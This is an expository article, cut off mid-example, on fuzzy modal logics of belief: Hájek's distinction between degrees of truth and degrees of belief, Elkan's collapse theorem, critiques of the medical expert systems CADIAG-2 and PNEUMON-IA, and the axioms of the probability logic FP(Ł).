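# Fuzzy Modal Logics of Belief and Probabilistic Accounts of Graded Belief

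## Degrees of truth and degrees of belief

Fuzzy modal logics of belief are formal systems for reasoning about how strongly an agent believes something, or how probable it is. They belong to many-valued logic, where a sentence can take any truth value from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). The Czech logician Petr Hájek and his co-workers developed such systems from the 1990s on, when nearly all logics of probability were based on two-valued logic. Their proposal depends on distinguishing degrees of truth from degrees of belief, although both are written as numbers from 0 to 1.

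A person might assign 0.7 to both "the coffee is hot" and "the coin landed heads", but the number means something different in each case. For the coffee, 0.7 is a degree of truth, which measures how well the drink fits the word "hot". Even if the temperature is known to a tenth of a degree, the sentence is still only 0.7 true, because "hot" has no sharp boundary. The coin either landed heads or it didn't, so 0.7 is the degree of belief of someone who hasn't looked yet but has some reason to expect heads, perhaps because the coin is bent. When she looks, her degree of belief becomes 1 or 0.

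A crisp proposition, such as "The coin landed heads", is either true or false, while a vague proposition, such as "The coffee is hot", can be true to a degree. A degree of truth is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how true a proposition is in a given situation. A degree of belief, also a number from 0 to 1, measures how strongly an agent believes a proposition.

*Fuzzy logic and probability* (Hájek, Godo and Esteva, 2013), a conference paper from 1995 cited here by the year of its online copy, treats fuzzy logic as the logic of vague propositions, which can be partly true. Probability, in contrast, concerns degrees of belief in crisp propositions. The word "uncertainty" can cover both, as when the fuzzy-set theorist H.-J. Zimmermann spoke of linguistic and stochastic uncertainty. But Hájek and colleagues add that if the word is reserved for degrees of belief, fuzzy logic does not deal with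 uncertainty at all. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a volume on Hájek's work, Esteva, Godo and colleagues put his contrast slightly differently. They say that a vague concept may permanently have an intermediate degree of truth, whereas an event that is unknown now will later turn out completely true or completely false.

Degrees of truth and degrees of belief also behave differently in compound sentences. Degrees of truth in fuzzy logic are truth-functional, meaning that the values of the parts determine the value of the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* gives the example "Carles is tall and Chris is rich", where we can compute how true the conjunction is from how true each half is. Hájek and colleagues point out that degrees of belief are not truth-functional, because the separate probabilities of two sentences do not determine the probability of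 their conjunction.

Truth-functionality is an assumption even for degrees of truth. Hájek and colleagues claim only that vague notions admit a truth-functional treatment, not that they require one. Voting semantics, described in an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic*, shows how much this assumes. In it, the degree of truth of "the coffee is hot" is the share of people in a crowd who say that it is. Without further conditions, these shares behave like probabilities and are not truth-functional. They are truth-functional only if each voter has a fixed level of scepticism and judges complex sentences in keeping with it. Esteva and colleagues also tend to believe that the mathematics of fuzzy logic does not capture vagueness satisfactorily, though they consider it more suitable than classical logic.

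### The Łukasiewicz connectives

The many-valued logic on which Hájek built is older than the word "fuzzy" in its technical sense. Jan Łukasiewicz and Alfred Tarski published it in 1930, and it was 1965 before Lotfi Zadeh introduced fuzzy sets, to which a thing can belong to a degree. Łukasiewicz logic needs just two basic connectives. Write x for the value of φ and y for the value of ψ. Then:

- negation, ¬φ, has the value 1 − x;
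- implication, φ → ψ, has the value min(1, 1 − x + y).

An implication φ → ψ is fully true when ψ is at least as true as φ. Otherwise, its value is 1 − (φ − ψ), where φ and ψ stand for their truth values. If φ has the value 0.7 and ψ the value 0.4, the implication has the value 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

The remaining connectives are abbreviations, and there are two "ands" and two "ors":

- strong conjunction, φ ⊙ ψ, is short for ¬(φ → ¬ψ) and has the value max(0, x + y − 1);
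- strong disjunction, φ ⊕ ψ, is short for ¬φ → ψ and has the value min(1, x + y);
- weak disjunction, φ ∨ ψ, is short for (φ → ψ) → ψ and has the value max(x, y);
- weak conjunction, φ ∧ ψ, is short for ¬(¬φ ∨ ¬ψ) and has the value min(x, y).

| x | y | ¬φ | φ → ψ | φ ⊙ ψ | φ ∧ ψ | φ ⊕ ψ | φ ∨ ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
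| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When the only inputs are 0 and 1, as in the bottom row, the two conjunctions agree with each other, as do the two disjunctions, and all four match the classical truth tables. Each pair differs for values in between. The usual motive for a second conjunction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, is that using a partly true hypothesis twice may leave us with less truth than using it once. Weak conjunction doesn't allow for this, since φ ∧ φ always has the same value as φ. Strong conjunction in effect adds up the shortfalls. If φ has the value 0.7, each use of it is 0.3 short of full truth, so two uses are 0.6 short and φ ⊙ φ has the value 0.4.

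Strong conjunction also gives a lower bound on the truth of a conclusion inferred from an implication and its antecedent. If φ is at least 0.7 true and φ → ψ is at least 0.8 true, then ψ is at least 0.5 true, which is the strong conjunction of 0.7 and 0.8. Strong disjunction is addition capped at 1. This will matter later because addition is the main operation in probability theory.

Two formulas are classically equivalent if they have the same value under every assignment of 0s and 1s to their variables, and equivalent in Łukasiewicz logic if they have the same value under every assignment of numbers from 0 to 1. Equivalence in Łukasiewicz logic implies classical equivalence, but the converse fails. For example, φ and φ ⊙ φ are classically equivalent but not equivalent in Łukasiewicz logic. Hájek and colleagues trace some well-known misunderstandings about fuzzy logic to neglect of this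 difference.

### Probability on formulas

Mathematicians usually define probability on sets of outcomes. Logicians often find it easier to define it directly on the formulas of a language. A finitely additive probability on formulas is a function μ that gives each formula φ a number μ(φ) between 0 and 1 and meets these conditions:

- μ gives 1 to every classical tautology and 0 to every classical contradiction;
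- if φ and ψ are classically equivalent, then μ(φ) = μ(ψ);
- if φ and ψ cannot both be true, then μ(φ ∨ ψ) = μ(φ) + μ(ψ).

"Finitely additive" refers to the last condition, which covers sums of finitely many terms. The usual probability theory on sets also requires additivity for infinite sequences, but logicians don't need this because every formula has finite length.

The condition about equivalent formulas follows from the others, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) lists it as a consequence. If φ and ψ are equivalent, then φ and ¬ψ cannot both be true or both be false, so μ(φ) + μ(¬ψ) = 1. The same holds for ψ and ¬ψ, so μ(ψ) + μ(¬ψ) = 1. Subtracting one equation from the other gives μ(φ) = μ(ψ).

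The measure μ gives the same value to formulas that are equivalent in classical logic, such as φ and "φ and φ", even where they differ in Łukasiewicz logic. This ties probability to crisp propositions. It also makes probability a demanding model of belief, because an agent whose degrees of belief are probabilities must give the same number to a short sentence and to every logical equivalent of it, however long and opaque, which no human does.

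The definition of a degree of belief does not require it to be a probability. Philosophers and cognitive scientists regularly model states of opinion by subjective probability functions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* notes, but treating degrees of belief as probabilities is a further step that needs its own defence.

Hans Reichenbach in 1949 and Hugues Leblanc in 1983 treated probabilities as truth values, so on their view probability logic is a many-valued logic. Tarski, and later Ernest Adams, objected that truth values ought to combine truth-functionally and that probabilities do not. Giangiacomo Gerla avoided this objection in 1994 by giving up truth-functionality, in a fuzzy system whose interpretations are exactly the probabilities on formulas. Hájek could not do the same because he wanted to keep the Łukasiewicz connectives, which are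 truth-functional.

### Possible worlds and modal operators

A possible world is a complete way that things might be. In a language of crisp sentences, each world assigns true or false to every basic sentence. Suppose Anna doesn't know whether a coin landed heads or whether it is raining. The sentences "the coin landed heads" and "it is raining" give four possible worlds. A probability measure gives each world a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Let Anna's weights be 0.4 for heads with rain, 0.3 for heads without rain, 0.1 for tails with rain and 0.2 for tails without rain.

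The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the worlds where it is true. So "the coin landed heads" has the probability 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, "it is raining" has 0.5, and their conjunction has 0.4. The disjunction has 0.8, which we can get by adding up three worlds or by taking 0.7 + 0.5 and subtracting the 0.4 that this sum counts twice. The picture also makes it obvious why equivalent sentences get equal probabilities: they are true in the same worlds. (With infinitely many worlds, single worlds may all have weight 0, and the measure applies to sets of worlds instead.)

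Modal logic uses possible worlds differently, to interpret modal operators. These are expressions, such as "necessarily" and "Anna believes that", that turn a sentence into a new sentence. An accessibility relation links each world to the worlds that count as possible from it. For belief, these are the worlds consistent with the agent's beliefs. "Anna believes that φ", written □φ, is true in a world if φ is true in every world accessible from it.

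Such an operator need not be truth-functional. Suppose that the coin landed heads. Then "the coin landed heads" and "the coin landed heads or tails" are both true, but Anna believes only the second. Whether she believes a sentence therefore depends on its truth value at other worlds as well as at the actual one.

Possible-world models carry over to many-valued logic with little change. In the fuzzy modal logics that Esteva and colleagues describe, a sentence has a degree of truth in each world. In Hájek's version, every world is accessible from every other, and the value of □φ is the lowest value that φ takes in any world (strictly, the greatest lower bound of its values). The value of ◇φ, "possibly φ", is the highest. If φ is "the coffee is hot" and has the values 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 in three worlds, then □φ has the value 0.4 and ◇φ has the value 0.9.

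These operators do not express graded belief. Applied to Anna's coin, □ gives 0 and ◇ gives 1, because she considers both worlds with heads and worlds with tails possible, and both operators ignore the weights. To return 0.7, an operator must use the measure.

### Hájek and the question of belief

Petr Hájek (1940–2016) began in set theory and moved on to formal arithmetic (Haniková 2015, *Petr Hájek*). He spent his career at the Academy of Sciences in Prague, where he directed the Institute of Computer Science from 1992 to 2000. Around 1980 he became interested in expert systems, programs that draw conclusions from rules of the form "A supports S with weight w". The weights represented how certain somebody was, and Hájek and his colleagues studied the algebra of combining them, including the rule for pooling evidence in the Dempster–Shafer theory, a generalisation of Bayesian probability.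 He also knew a logic of partial truth from reviewing Jan Pavelka's thesis, defended in 1976, which extended Łukasiewicz logic to allow reasoning from partly true premises. In the early 1990s he set out to explain what separates fuzzy logic from the many other approaches to reasoning under uncertainty, and he insisted on the difference between degrees of truth and degrees of belief. His 1998 book *Metamathematics of Fuzzy Logic* established fuzzy logic as a branch of mathematical logic. But if fuzzy logic is about truth and not about belief, can it be of any use for reasoning about belief? In 1994 Hájek and Dagmar Harmancová answered that it can, because "probable" is itself a vague word. A crisp sentence such as "the coin landed heads" is true or false, but "it is probable that the coin landed heads" can be more or less true.

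Three proposals are easy to confuse. The truth-functional proposal, which Hájek rejected, equates the degree of belief in φ with the truth value of φ and computes the degree for a compound sentence from the degrees for its parts. The probabilistic proposal, which Hájek and colleagues worked out in detail, applies a many-valued operator P to φ, so that Pφ is the vague sentence "φ is probable" and its truth value is the probability μ(φ). The non-probabilistic proposal uses the same kind of operator but takes its value from another measure, such as a necessity measure, which gives a conjunction the smaller of the values of its parts.

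## Why a degree of belief cannot be the truth value of the sentence believed

The proposal to treat "probable" as a vague word first appeared in *Medical fuzzy expert systems and reasoning about beliefs* (Hájek and Harmancová, 1994), a critique of two expert systems that use fuzzy logic to suggest diagnoses. Both systems attach grades of certainty or frequency to medical statements and seem to calculate with these grades as if they were degrees of truth.

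PNEUMON-IA is a system for pneumonia, built on a general-purpose program called MILORD. According to one of its rules, enterobacteria are "quite possible" as the cause if community-acquired pneumonia is "almost sure", bacterial disease is "possible" and the absence of aspiration is "very possible". Hájek and Harmancová found that the system first handles its nine such expressions as hedges, words that, like "very", modify a claim of truth, but later seems to treat them as the truth values of a nine-valued logic. They asked what "bacterial disease is possible" means. If a patient either has a bacterial disease or doesn't, "possible" describes somebody's belief, but if bacterial disease is a matter of degree, "quite true" would be a better label than "quite possible".

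The other system, CADIAG-2, comes from the Medical University of Vienna. Under one of its rules, men in a certain age range who have low back pain, limited movement of the lower spine and reduced chest expansion may have ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. The rule has two numbers, one for how often these findings occur with the disease ("very often") and one for how strongly they confirm it ("very strong"). "Low back pain" is vague, so a degree of truth suits it. But the rule's numbers are relative frequencies, which behave like probabilities, and the system uses them in a truth-functional calculation.

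Hájek and Harmancová asked what could justify calculating with degrees of belief as if they were truth-functional. Degrees of belief are not truth-functional, they argued, so such a calculation can lead to wrong conclusions. They still thought the practical results might well be very good, thanks to careful tuning and the simplicity of the deductions.

### A fair coin

Suppose that degrees of belief were truth-functional. Then some function F would give the degree of belief in any conjunction from the degrees of belief in its two halves. Anna has tossed a fair coin and hasn't looked at it, so she believes "heads" to degree 0.5 and "tails" to degree 0.5. Now consider two conjunctions:

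- "Heads and heads" says no more than "heads", so she believes it to degree 0.5. Hence F(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5.
- "Heads and tails" cannot be true, so she believes it to degree 0. Hence F(0.5, 0.5) = 0.

A function cannot have two values for the same inputs, so F does not exist. Disjunction has the same problem, since "heads or heads" has degree 0.5 and "heads or tails" has degree 1. Only negation avoids this problem, because the probability of ¬φ is always 1 minus the probability of φ.

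Elkan (1994) points out in *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* that if two sentences have probabilities x and y, their conjunction has a probability of at least max(0, x + y − 1) and at most min(x, y). These limits are the values of the strong and the weak conjunction, respectively, in Łukasiewicz logic. One of Anna's two conjunctions is at the lower limit and the other is at the upper, while "heads on this toss and heads on the next" falls between them, at 0.25. The right value depends on how the two events are related, which cannot be determined from the probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 alone.

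Choosing a different rule for "and" fixes one error but creates another. De Silva and Attikiouzel, replying to Elkan, imagine that a plane has crashed and nobody knows whether John Doe survived. If "John Doe is alive" has the value 0.5, then so does "John Doe is dead", and the minimum rule gives 0.5 to "John Doe is both dead and alive". Strong conjunction would correctly give 0, but it would also give 0 to "John Doe is alive and John Doe is alive", which should have the value 0.5.

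The trouble arises even without numbers between 0 and 1. *Degrees of Truth, Ill-Known Sets and Contradiction* makes the same point about all-or-nothing belief, where a sentence has the value 1 if the agent believes it and 0 if she doesn't. Before Anna looks at the coin, "heads" and "tails" both have the value 0. Yet "heads or tails" has the value 1, while "heads or heads" has the value 0.

### The collapse to 0 and 1

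The coin shows that probabilities are not truth-functional, but a degree of belief need not be a probability. Could some other measure of belief be truth-functional? A general result rules this out under weak assumptions. Let v give each sentence a number from 0 to 1, and suppose that:

- v gives the same number to classically equivalent sentences;
- v gives 1 to every classical tautology and 0 to every classical contradiction;
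- v is truth-functional for "and" and "or", so that v(φ ∧ ψ) = F(v(φ), v(ψ)) and v(φ ∨ ψ) = G(v(φ), v(ψ)) for some functions F and G;
- F and G are monotone, meaning that raising an input never lowers the output.

Then v takes only the values 0 and 1.

To prove this, take any sentence φ and write x for v(φ) and y for v(¬φ). Since φ is equivalent to both φ ∧ φ and φ ∨ φ, we have F(x, x) = x and G(x, x) = x. Since φ ∧ ¬φ is a contradiction and φ ∨ ¬φ is a tautology, we also have F(x, y) = 0 and G(x, y) = 1. If x is at most y, then x = F(x, x) ≤ F(x, y) = 0, so x is 0. If x is at least y, then 1 = G(x, y) ≤ G(x, x) = x, so x is 1. If x and y were equal, as they are for the fair coin, x would have to be both 0 and 1, which is impossible.

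The same argument applied to ¬φ shows that y is 1 when x is 0, and 0 when x is 1. So an agent with truth-functional beliefs would be certain of the answer to every question, and could not suspend judgement as Anna does before she looks.

A bent coin shows why the proof needs monotone functions. Suppose heads has probability 0.7 and the language can describe only one toss. Up to equivalence, it has four sentences: a contradiction, "tails", "heads" and a tautology, with probabilities 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. Because these probabilities all differ, each belongs to only one sentence, so the values of the parts fix the value of every compound. But the resulting F is not monotone. "Tails and tails" has the value 0.3, and replacing the second "tails" with the more probable "heads" lowers the value to 0. Even this F fails once the language can describe a second, independent toss of the same coin. "Heads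 on the first toss" has probability 0.7 when conjoined with itself, but 0.49 when conjoined with "heads on the second toss", which is equally probable.

Elkan first published his version of the result in 1993. It assumes the connectives that Zadeh proposed for fuzzy sets, with minimum for "and", maximum for "or" and 1 − x for "not". It also assumes one classical equivalence, between ¬(φ ∧ ¬ψ) and ψ ∨ (¬φ ∧ ¬ψ), which both express "if φ then ψ". If φ has the value 0.2 and ψ the value 0.4, the first of these sentences has the value 0.8 and the second 0.6. Elkan proves that the two sentences always have the same value only if every sentence has either the value of φ or 1 minus that value. This leaves two values for the whole language, and they must be 0 and 1 if contradictions have the value 0.

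Elkan also quotes an earlier theorem of Didier Dubois and Henri Prade, which covers a wider class of connectives. *Can We Enforce Full Compositionality in Uncertainty Calculi?* (1994), a later paper by the two, shows that degrees of uncertainty for classical propositions cannot be fully compositional, meaning truth-functional. Dubois and Prade also tried an almost compositional calculus there and found that it could express too little to be useful.

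### The dispute over Elkan's paper

Elkan took his theorem to count against fuzzy logic itself. He acknowledged that fuzzy logic avoids the collapse if it recognises fewer equivalences, but argued that it then allows only restricted reasoning. A journal published the 1994 version of his paper with replies, and Dubois, Prade and Smets gave the most detailed one on this point. They answered that no serious author on fuzzy sets had ever required classically equivalent sentences to have equal degrees of truth. For a man 1.75 metres tall, "he is tall" and "he is not tall" may each be true to degree 0.5. The minimum rule then gives "he is tall and not tall" the value 0.5, which is reasonable for a borderline case.

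Each of the two Łukasiewicz conjunctions blocks the general proof at a different step. Weak conjunction doesn't always give 0 to φ ∧ ¬φ. Strong conjunction always gives 0 to φ ⊙ ¬φ, but φ ⊙ φ can be less true than φ. Both results are acceptable for vague sentences but not for crisp ones, because "heads and heads" describes the same event as "heads", and "heads and not heads" is impossible. So the collapse rules out truth-functional degrees of belief in crisp sentences, but not truth-functional degrees of truth for vague ones.

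A reviewer of *Elkan's theoretical argument, reconsidered* (2001), a later paper on the dispute, called Elkan's theorem an "almost obvious fact". In another argument, Elkan imagined a melon with evidence of strength 0.5 that it is red inside and evidence of strength 0.8 that it is green outside. He defined a watermelon as anything that is red inside and green outside. The minimum rule gives "this is a watermelon" the strength 0.5, but Elkan thought it should be higher because the two features reinforce each other. Dubois, Prade and Smets replied that this objection also applies to probability theory, since a conjunction is never more probable than its less probable half.

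Elkan had also searched the technical literature and found no expert system in use that relied mainly on fuzzy logic to reason under uncertainty. Dubois, Prade and Smets named several systems in reply, including CADIAG-2 and MILORD. A few months later, Hájek and Harmancová criticised CADIAG-2 and a system built on MILORD for neglecting the distinction on which this defence of fuzzy logic depends.

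### What the numbers in CADIAG-2 mean

In *Formal approaches to rule-based systems in medicine* (2012), Ciabattoni, Picado Muiño and colleagues compared three attempts to give CADIAG-2 the theoretical basis it lacked. The system takes degrees of truth as input and outputs degrees of certainty. A temperature of 37.8 °C, for example, might make "the patient has a fever" 0.3 true. If a rule has weight d and its condition is true to degree t, the system assigns the smaller of d and t to the disease. When several rules support the same disease, it keeps the largest result. Pain on taking the first steps after rest supports primary osteoarthritis to degree 0.4, and an earlier bone operation on a joint supports it to degree 0.2. A patient with both gets 0.4, the same as a patient with only the pain.

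The system uses the rules for "not" and "and" from Elkan's theorem. If "the patient has osteoarthritis" has the value 0.4, its negation has the value 0.6, and "the patient has osteoarthritis and does not have it" has the value 0.4. The same problem arose with John Doe, and it leaves the meaning of the 0.4 unclear.

One answer is to read every number as a degree of compatibility. On this reading, 0.4 measures how well the known facts fit the conjecture that the patient has the disease. Ciabattoni and colleagues describe a fuzzy logic that uses this reading and reproduces all of CADIAG-2's conclusions, along with some others. Suppose that β follows with weight 1 from α and, separately, from ¬α. CADIAG-2 may conclude nothing about β, while the fuzzy logic concludes that β is at least 0.5 true, because either α or ¬α must be at least 0.5 true. If α is crisp and the rules have no exceptions, the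 correct value for β is 1.

Another answer is to read the numbers as probabilities, with the weight of a rule as a conditional probability. This suits the weights well, but CADIAG-2's use of minimum and maximum has no basis in probability theory. The probabilistic version has to keep those steps unchanged, and it covers only rules that link one finding or disease to another.

Both readings helped find mistakes in the rules. Under the fuzzy reading, a check of most of the rules found 11 minimal inconsistent groups. In one of them, chorea minor (a movement disorder) excludes reactive arthritis, the absence of reactive arthritis excludes rheumatic fever, but chorea minor indicates rheumatic fever to degree 0.99. The probabilistic check found 695 conflicts. In the most common type, a finding makes one disease more probable than another, although under another rule the first disease never occurs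 without the second. Changing "never" to "almost never" removes the conflict, because patients with that finding could be the rare exceptions.

In the remaining approach, symptoms are vague and have degrees of truth, while diseases are crisp. An operator applied to "the patient has the disease" yields a degree of certainty, in this case a necessity measure. This is an instance of the non-probabilistic proposal, and it makes the distinction that Hájek and Harmancová found missing from the original system. However, if one symptom supports two mutually exclusive diseases to degrees 0.8 and 0.7, the logic derives to degree 0.7 that the patient has both, which contradicts the rule that nobody can have both.

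Ciabattoni and colleagues concede that none of the three approaches fully justifies taking the minimum of a rule's weight and the truth of its condition. Earlier critics had asked on behalf of the system's users, "How should I actually understand this number?" Ciabattoni and colleagues reply that we cannot expect a calculation that starts from compatibilities to end in a probability. That is fair, but it doesn't explain why the minimum is the right way to combine compatibilities. They defend the minimum on the grounds that the system performs well, with more than 80% of its diagnoses matching those of physicians.

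A system's good performance is weak evidence for its particular way of combining numbers. In his reply to Elkan, Chandrasekaran describes an experiment on MYCIN, the forerunner of such medical systems. Researchers replaced its certainty values with coarser ones, and it solved the same cases as well as before. MYCIN had enough medical knowledge that the exact numbers didn't matter for most questions. The same may be true of CADIAG-2, which has about 20,000 rules.

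### Two translations into fuzzy logic

Hájek and Harmancová asked what one could safely infer by treating probabilities as truth values, rather than concluding that fuzzy logic should avoid probability. They used a simplified form of Pavelka's logic, now known as Rational Pavelka Logic. Its proofs consist of pairs such as (φ, 0.7), which means that φ is at least 0.7 true. From (φ, r) and (φ → ψ, s) we may derive (ψ, r ⊙ s). The logic also has truth constants, sentences with a fixed value such as 0.7.

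The direct translation keeps the same sentences in both logics and reads (φ, r) as the claim that φ, taken as an ordinary two-valued sentence, has a probability of at least r. Both Łukasiewicz conjunctions become the classical "and". Despite the coin argument, this translation works for any proof that doesn't use truth constants. The axioms of Łukasiewicz logic are classical tautologies, so their probability is 1. The derivation rule also holds, because φ → ψ is classically true when φ is false or ψ is true, so its probability is at most 1 − μ(φ) + μ(ψ). If μ(φ) is at least r and μ(φ → ψ) is at least s, then μ(ψ) is at least r + s − 1.

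The translation is safe because its numbers are only lower bounds. From (p, 0.7) and (q, 0.7), the logic without constants proves p ∧ q to degree at most 0.4, and two events with probability 0.7 may occur together with probability only 0.4. With a constant for 0.7, we can prove that p and q are each at least as true as the constant, so their weak conjunction is too, which gives (p ∧ q, 0.7). This bound is correct for degrees of truth but not for probabilities. The classical reading cannot translate the constant, because no crisp sentence corresponds to a constant that is always 0.7 true.

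The cautious translation instead uses the vague sentence Pφ, "φ is PROBABLE", whose truth value is μ(φ). Łukasiewicz logic then combines sentences such as Pφ and Pψ truth-functionally, while μ gives the probabilities of the formulas inside P. For the fair coin, "heads is probable and tails is probable" has the value 0.5 under weak conjunction, and "heads and tails is probable" has the value 0. These values don't conflict, because they belong to different sentences.

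To apply this to an expert system, Hájek and Harmancová replace each basic sentence p in a rule by Pp. The rule "if p then q" with the weight 0.9 becomes (Pp → Pq, 0.9), meaning that q is at most 0.1 less probable than p. If the system then proves Pq to degree r, μ(q) is at least r. This holds for any fuzzy logic with a sound version of the derivation rule, whereas the direct translation relies on the Łukasiewicz implication.

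The cautious translation is also less informative because it compares the probabilities of two events without specifying how the events are related. For the fair coin, "if heads is probable, then tails is probable" is fully true, although heads excludes tails. Under the direct translation, "if heads then tails" has a probability of only 0.5. Hájek and Harmancová warn that their rules do not cover conditional probabilities, which a diagnosis mainly requires.

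If a theory contains Pp only for basic sentences p, its link with probability is trivial, because any choice of values for these sentences agrees with some probability measure. It becomes more interesting when we allow Pφ for every crisp φ, however complex. We can then write down axioms that are fully true for every probability measure, such as these:

- Pφ → P(φ ∨ ψ);
- P(φ ∧ ψ) → (Pφ ∧ Pψ);
- (Pφ ⊙ Pψ) → P(φ ∧ ψ).

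The last two express the upper and lower limits on the probability of a conjunction, using the two Łukasiewicz conjunctions. Hájek and Harmancová left open whether some set of axioms of this kind is complete for probability, meaning that anything that holds under every probability measure satisfying given assumptions can be proved from those assumptions. A year later, Hájek and colleagues showed that such a set exists.

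## Hájek's logic of "probably"

The axioms Hájek and colleagues found belong to a logic now usually called FP(Ł). It uses classical logic for events and Łukasiewicz logic for statements about their probability. Four axiom schemes link the two, and the assignments of truth values that satisfy all four are exactly the probability measures.

### A language in two layers

The formulas of FP(Ł) come in three kinds:

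- An event formula combines basic sentences, such as "heads" and "rain", by classical connectives. An example is heads ∧ ¬rain.
- An atom is an event formula with the operator P in front of it, such as P(heads ∧ ¬rain), "it is probable that the coin landed heads and it is not raining".
- An upper-layer formula combines atoms by Łukasiewicz connectives, as in P(heads) ⊕ ¬P(rain).

The symbols ∧, ∨, → and ¬ appear in both layers. They are classical inside P and Łukasiewicz connectives outside it.

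The language excludes nesting, as in P(P(heads) ⊕ P(rain)), and mixing, as in rain → P(heads). Both restrictions fit the way formulas get their values. A model consists of possible worlds, a classical valuation for each world and a finitely additive probability measure μ on sets of worlds. The value of P(rain) is the measure of the set of worlds where it is raining. If P(rain) has the value 0.5, there is no set of worlds where it is simply true, so there is no set for μ to measure when we put another P in front. Mixing would combine formulas that are evaluated differently. "Rain" may be true in one world and false in another, but in *Classical and Fuzzy Two-Layered Modal Logics for Uncertainty*, Baldi, Cintula and Noguera (2020) evaluate upper-layer formulas, such as P(heads), only for the model as a whole. *Two-layered logics for paraconsistent probabilities* (2023) defends the ban on nesting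 on the grounds that people rarely say "it is probable that it is probable that φ", although agents who reason about each other's beliefs need something like nesting.

In 1995, Hájek and colleagues introduced a new propositional variable for each event formula φ and read it as "φ is PROBABLE", so their logic was a set of assumptions within an existing many-valued logic. Hájek's 1998 book replaced these variables with formulas containing an operator P, which is the notation used here. The older version makes it clear that, in Łukasiewicz logic alone, P(rain) and P(¬rain) are two unrelated variables, and only additional axioms can connect them.

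### Two ways to say "and"

Anna's weights from the first section give P(heads) the value 0.7 and P(rain) the value 0.5. "Heads is probable and rain is probable" has the value 0.5 with weak conjunction and 0.2 with strong conjunction. "Heads and rain is probable", which is P(heads ∧ rain), has the value 0.4.

If the weights change to 0.2 for heads with rain, 0.5 for heads without rain, 0.3 for tails with rain and 0 for tails without rain, P(heads) and P(rain) keep their values, so both conjunctions of these two atoms do too. But the value of P(heads ∧ rain) falls from 0.4 to 0.2, since the dependence between events affects only connectives inside P.

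An older approach also treats "probably" as an operator, but makes "probably φ" a two-valued sentence. Cintula (2017), in the lecture *Mathematical Fuzzy Logic*, traces this approach to Charles Hamblin, who in 1959 read "probably φ" as true if the probability of φ reaches a given threshold. Fagin, Halpern and others later used a separate operator for every threshold. Cintula explains that a single many-valued operator can replace all of these because its truth value gives the probability of φ.

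Hájek and colleagues stipulate that the truth value of Pφ equals μ(φ), saying "we are free to define" it so. One could instead treat "φ is probable" as completely false whenever the probability of φ is below one half. However, the values of Pφ would then not add up as probabilities do, and the Łukasiewicz connectives could not express the laws of probability as directly.

Even without numbers in the language, we can express a good deal:

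- Pψ → Pφ is fully true exactly when φ is at least as probable as ψ.
- Pφ ↔ ¬Pφ is fully true exactly when φ has probability 0.5. (The value of a biconditional is 1 − |x − y|, so it is fully true only when both sides have the same value.)
- (Pψ ⊕ Pψ) → Pφ is fully true when φ is at least twice as probable as ψ. It is also fully true when ψ has a probability of 0.5 or more and φ is certain, because strong disjunction stops at 1.

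### Proofs to a degree

Łukasiewicz logic treats assumptions as fully true, so assuming P(rain) means assuming that rain has probability 1. This is much stronger than the English sentence "rain is probable". Usually we know only a bound on the probability or an estimate of it, so we need a way to assume a sentence to some degree. Hájek and colleagues used Rational Pavelka Logic, whose graded formulas (φ, r) state that φ is true to at least degree r.

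The logic has a truth constant for each rational number from 0 to 1. Bookkeeping axioms ensure that the constants obey the right arithmetic. For example, they make 0.4 → 0.3 equivalent to 0.9, and ¬0.4 equivalent to 0.6. All logical axioms have degree 1. Modus ponens leads from (φ, r) and (φ → ψ, s) to (ψ, r ⊙ s). Another rule, truth constant introduction, leads from (φ, s) to (r → φ, r → s). For example, if φ is at least 0.7 true, then 0.9 → φ is at least 0.8 true, since 1 − 0.9 + 0.7 = 0.8.

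A theory assigns each formula the degree to which we assume it, which is 0 if we assume nothing about the formula. A model of the theory is an evaluation in which every formula is true to at least the degree the theory assigns it.

Two numbers then describe how well a theory T supports a formula φ. The provability degree is the least upper bound of all r for which T proves (φ, r). The truth degree is the greatest lower bound of the values that φ takes in the models of T. The two degrees are equal for every theory and every formula, a result known as Pavelka-style completeness.

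In his 1998 book, Hájek replaced the pairs with ordinary formulas. The pair (φ, 0.7) becomes 0.7 → φ, which is fully true exactly when φ is at least 0.7 true. Applied to probabilities, 0.8 → Pφ means that φ has a probability of at least 0.8, Pφ → 0.8 means at most 0.8, and Pφ ↔ 0.8 means exactly 0.8. In *An Approach to Inconsistency-Tolerant Reasoning About Probability Based on Łukasiewicz Logic*, Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2026) call the version of the logic with constants FP(RPL) and the version without them FP(Ł). They also note that the constants add less than they seem to, because the formula p ↔ ¬p already forces p to have the value 0.5, and similar formulas exist for all other rational numbers. Hájek could therefore reduce proofs from finitely many assumptions in Rational Pavelka Logic to proofs in plain Łukasiewicz logic.

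### The four axioms

Hájek and colleagues adopted the following axioms for all event formulas φ and ψ, each to degree 1:

- FP1: Pφ, whenever φ is an axiom of classical propositional logic;
- FP2: P(φ → ψ) → (Pφ → Pψ);
- FP3: P(¬φ) ↔ ¬Pφ;
- FP4: P(φ ∨ ψ) ↔ ((Pφ → P(φ ∧ ψ)) → Pψ).

FP1 makes the axioms of classical logic certain. FP2 ensures that if φ → ψ and φ are both highly probable, ψ cannot be very improbable. FP3 makes the probabilities of φ and ¬φ add up to 1. Without FP3, an evaluation that gave every atom the value 1, even P(rain ∧ ¬rain), would satisfy the remaining axioms.

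FP4 is additivity in disguise. Probability theory requires that μ(φ ∨ ψ) = μ(φ) + μ(ψ) − μ(φ ∧ ψ). Suppose that μ(φ) = 0.6, μ(ψ) = 0.5 and μ(φ ∧ ψ) = 0.3, so that the disjunction should have probability 0.8. We can work out the right-hand side of FP4 from the inside:

- Pφ → P(φ ∧ ψ) has the value 1 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.7.
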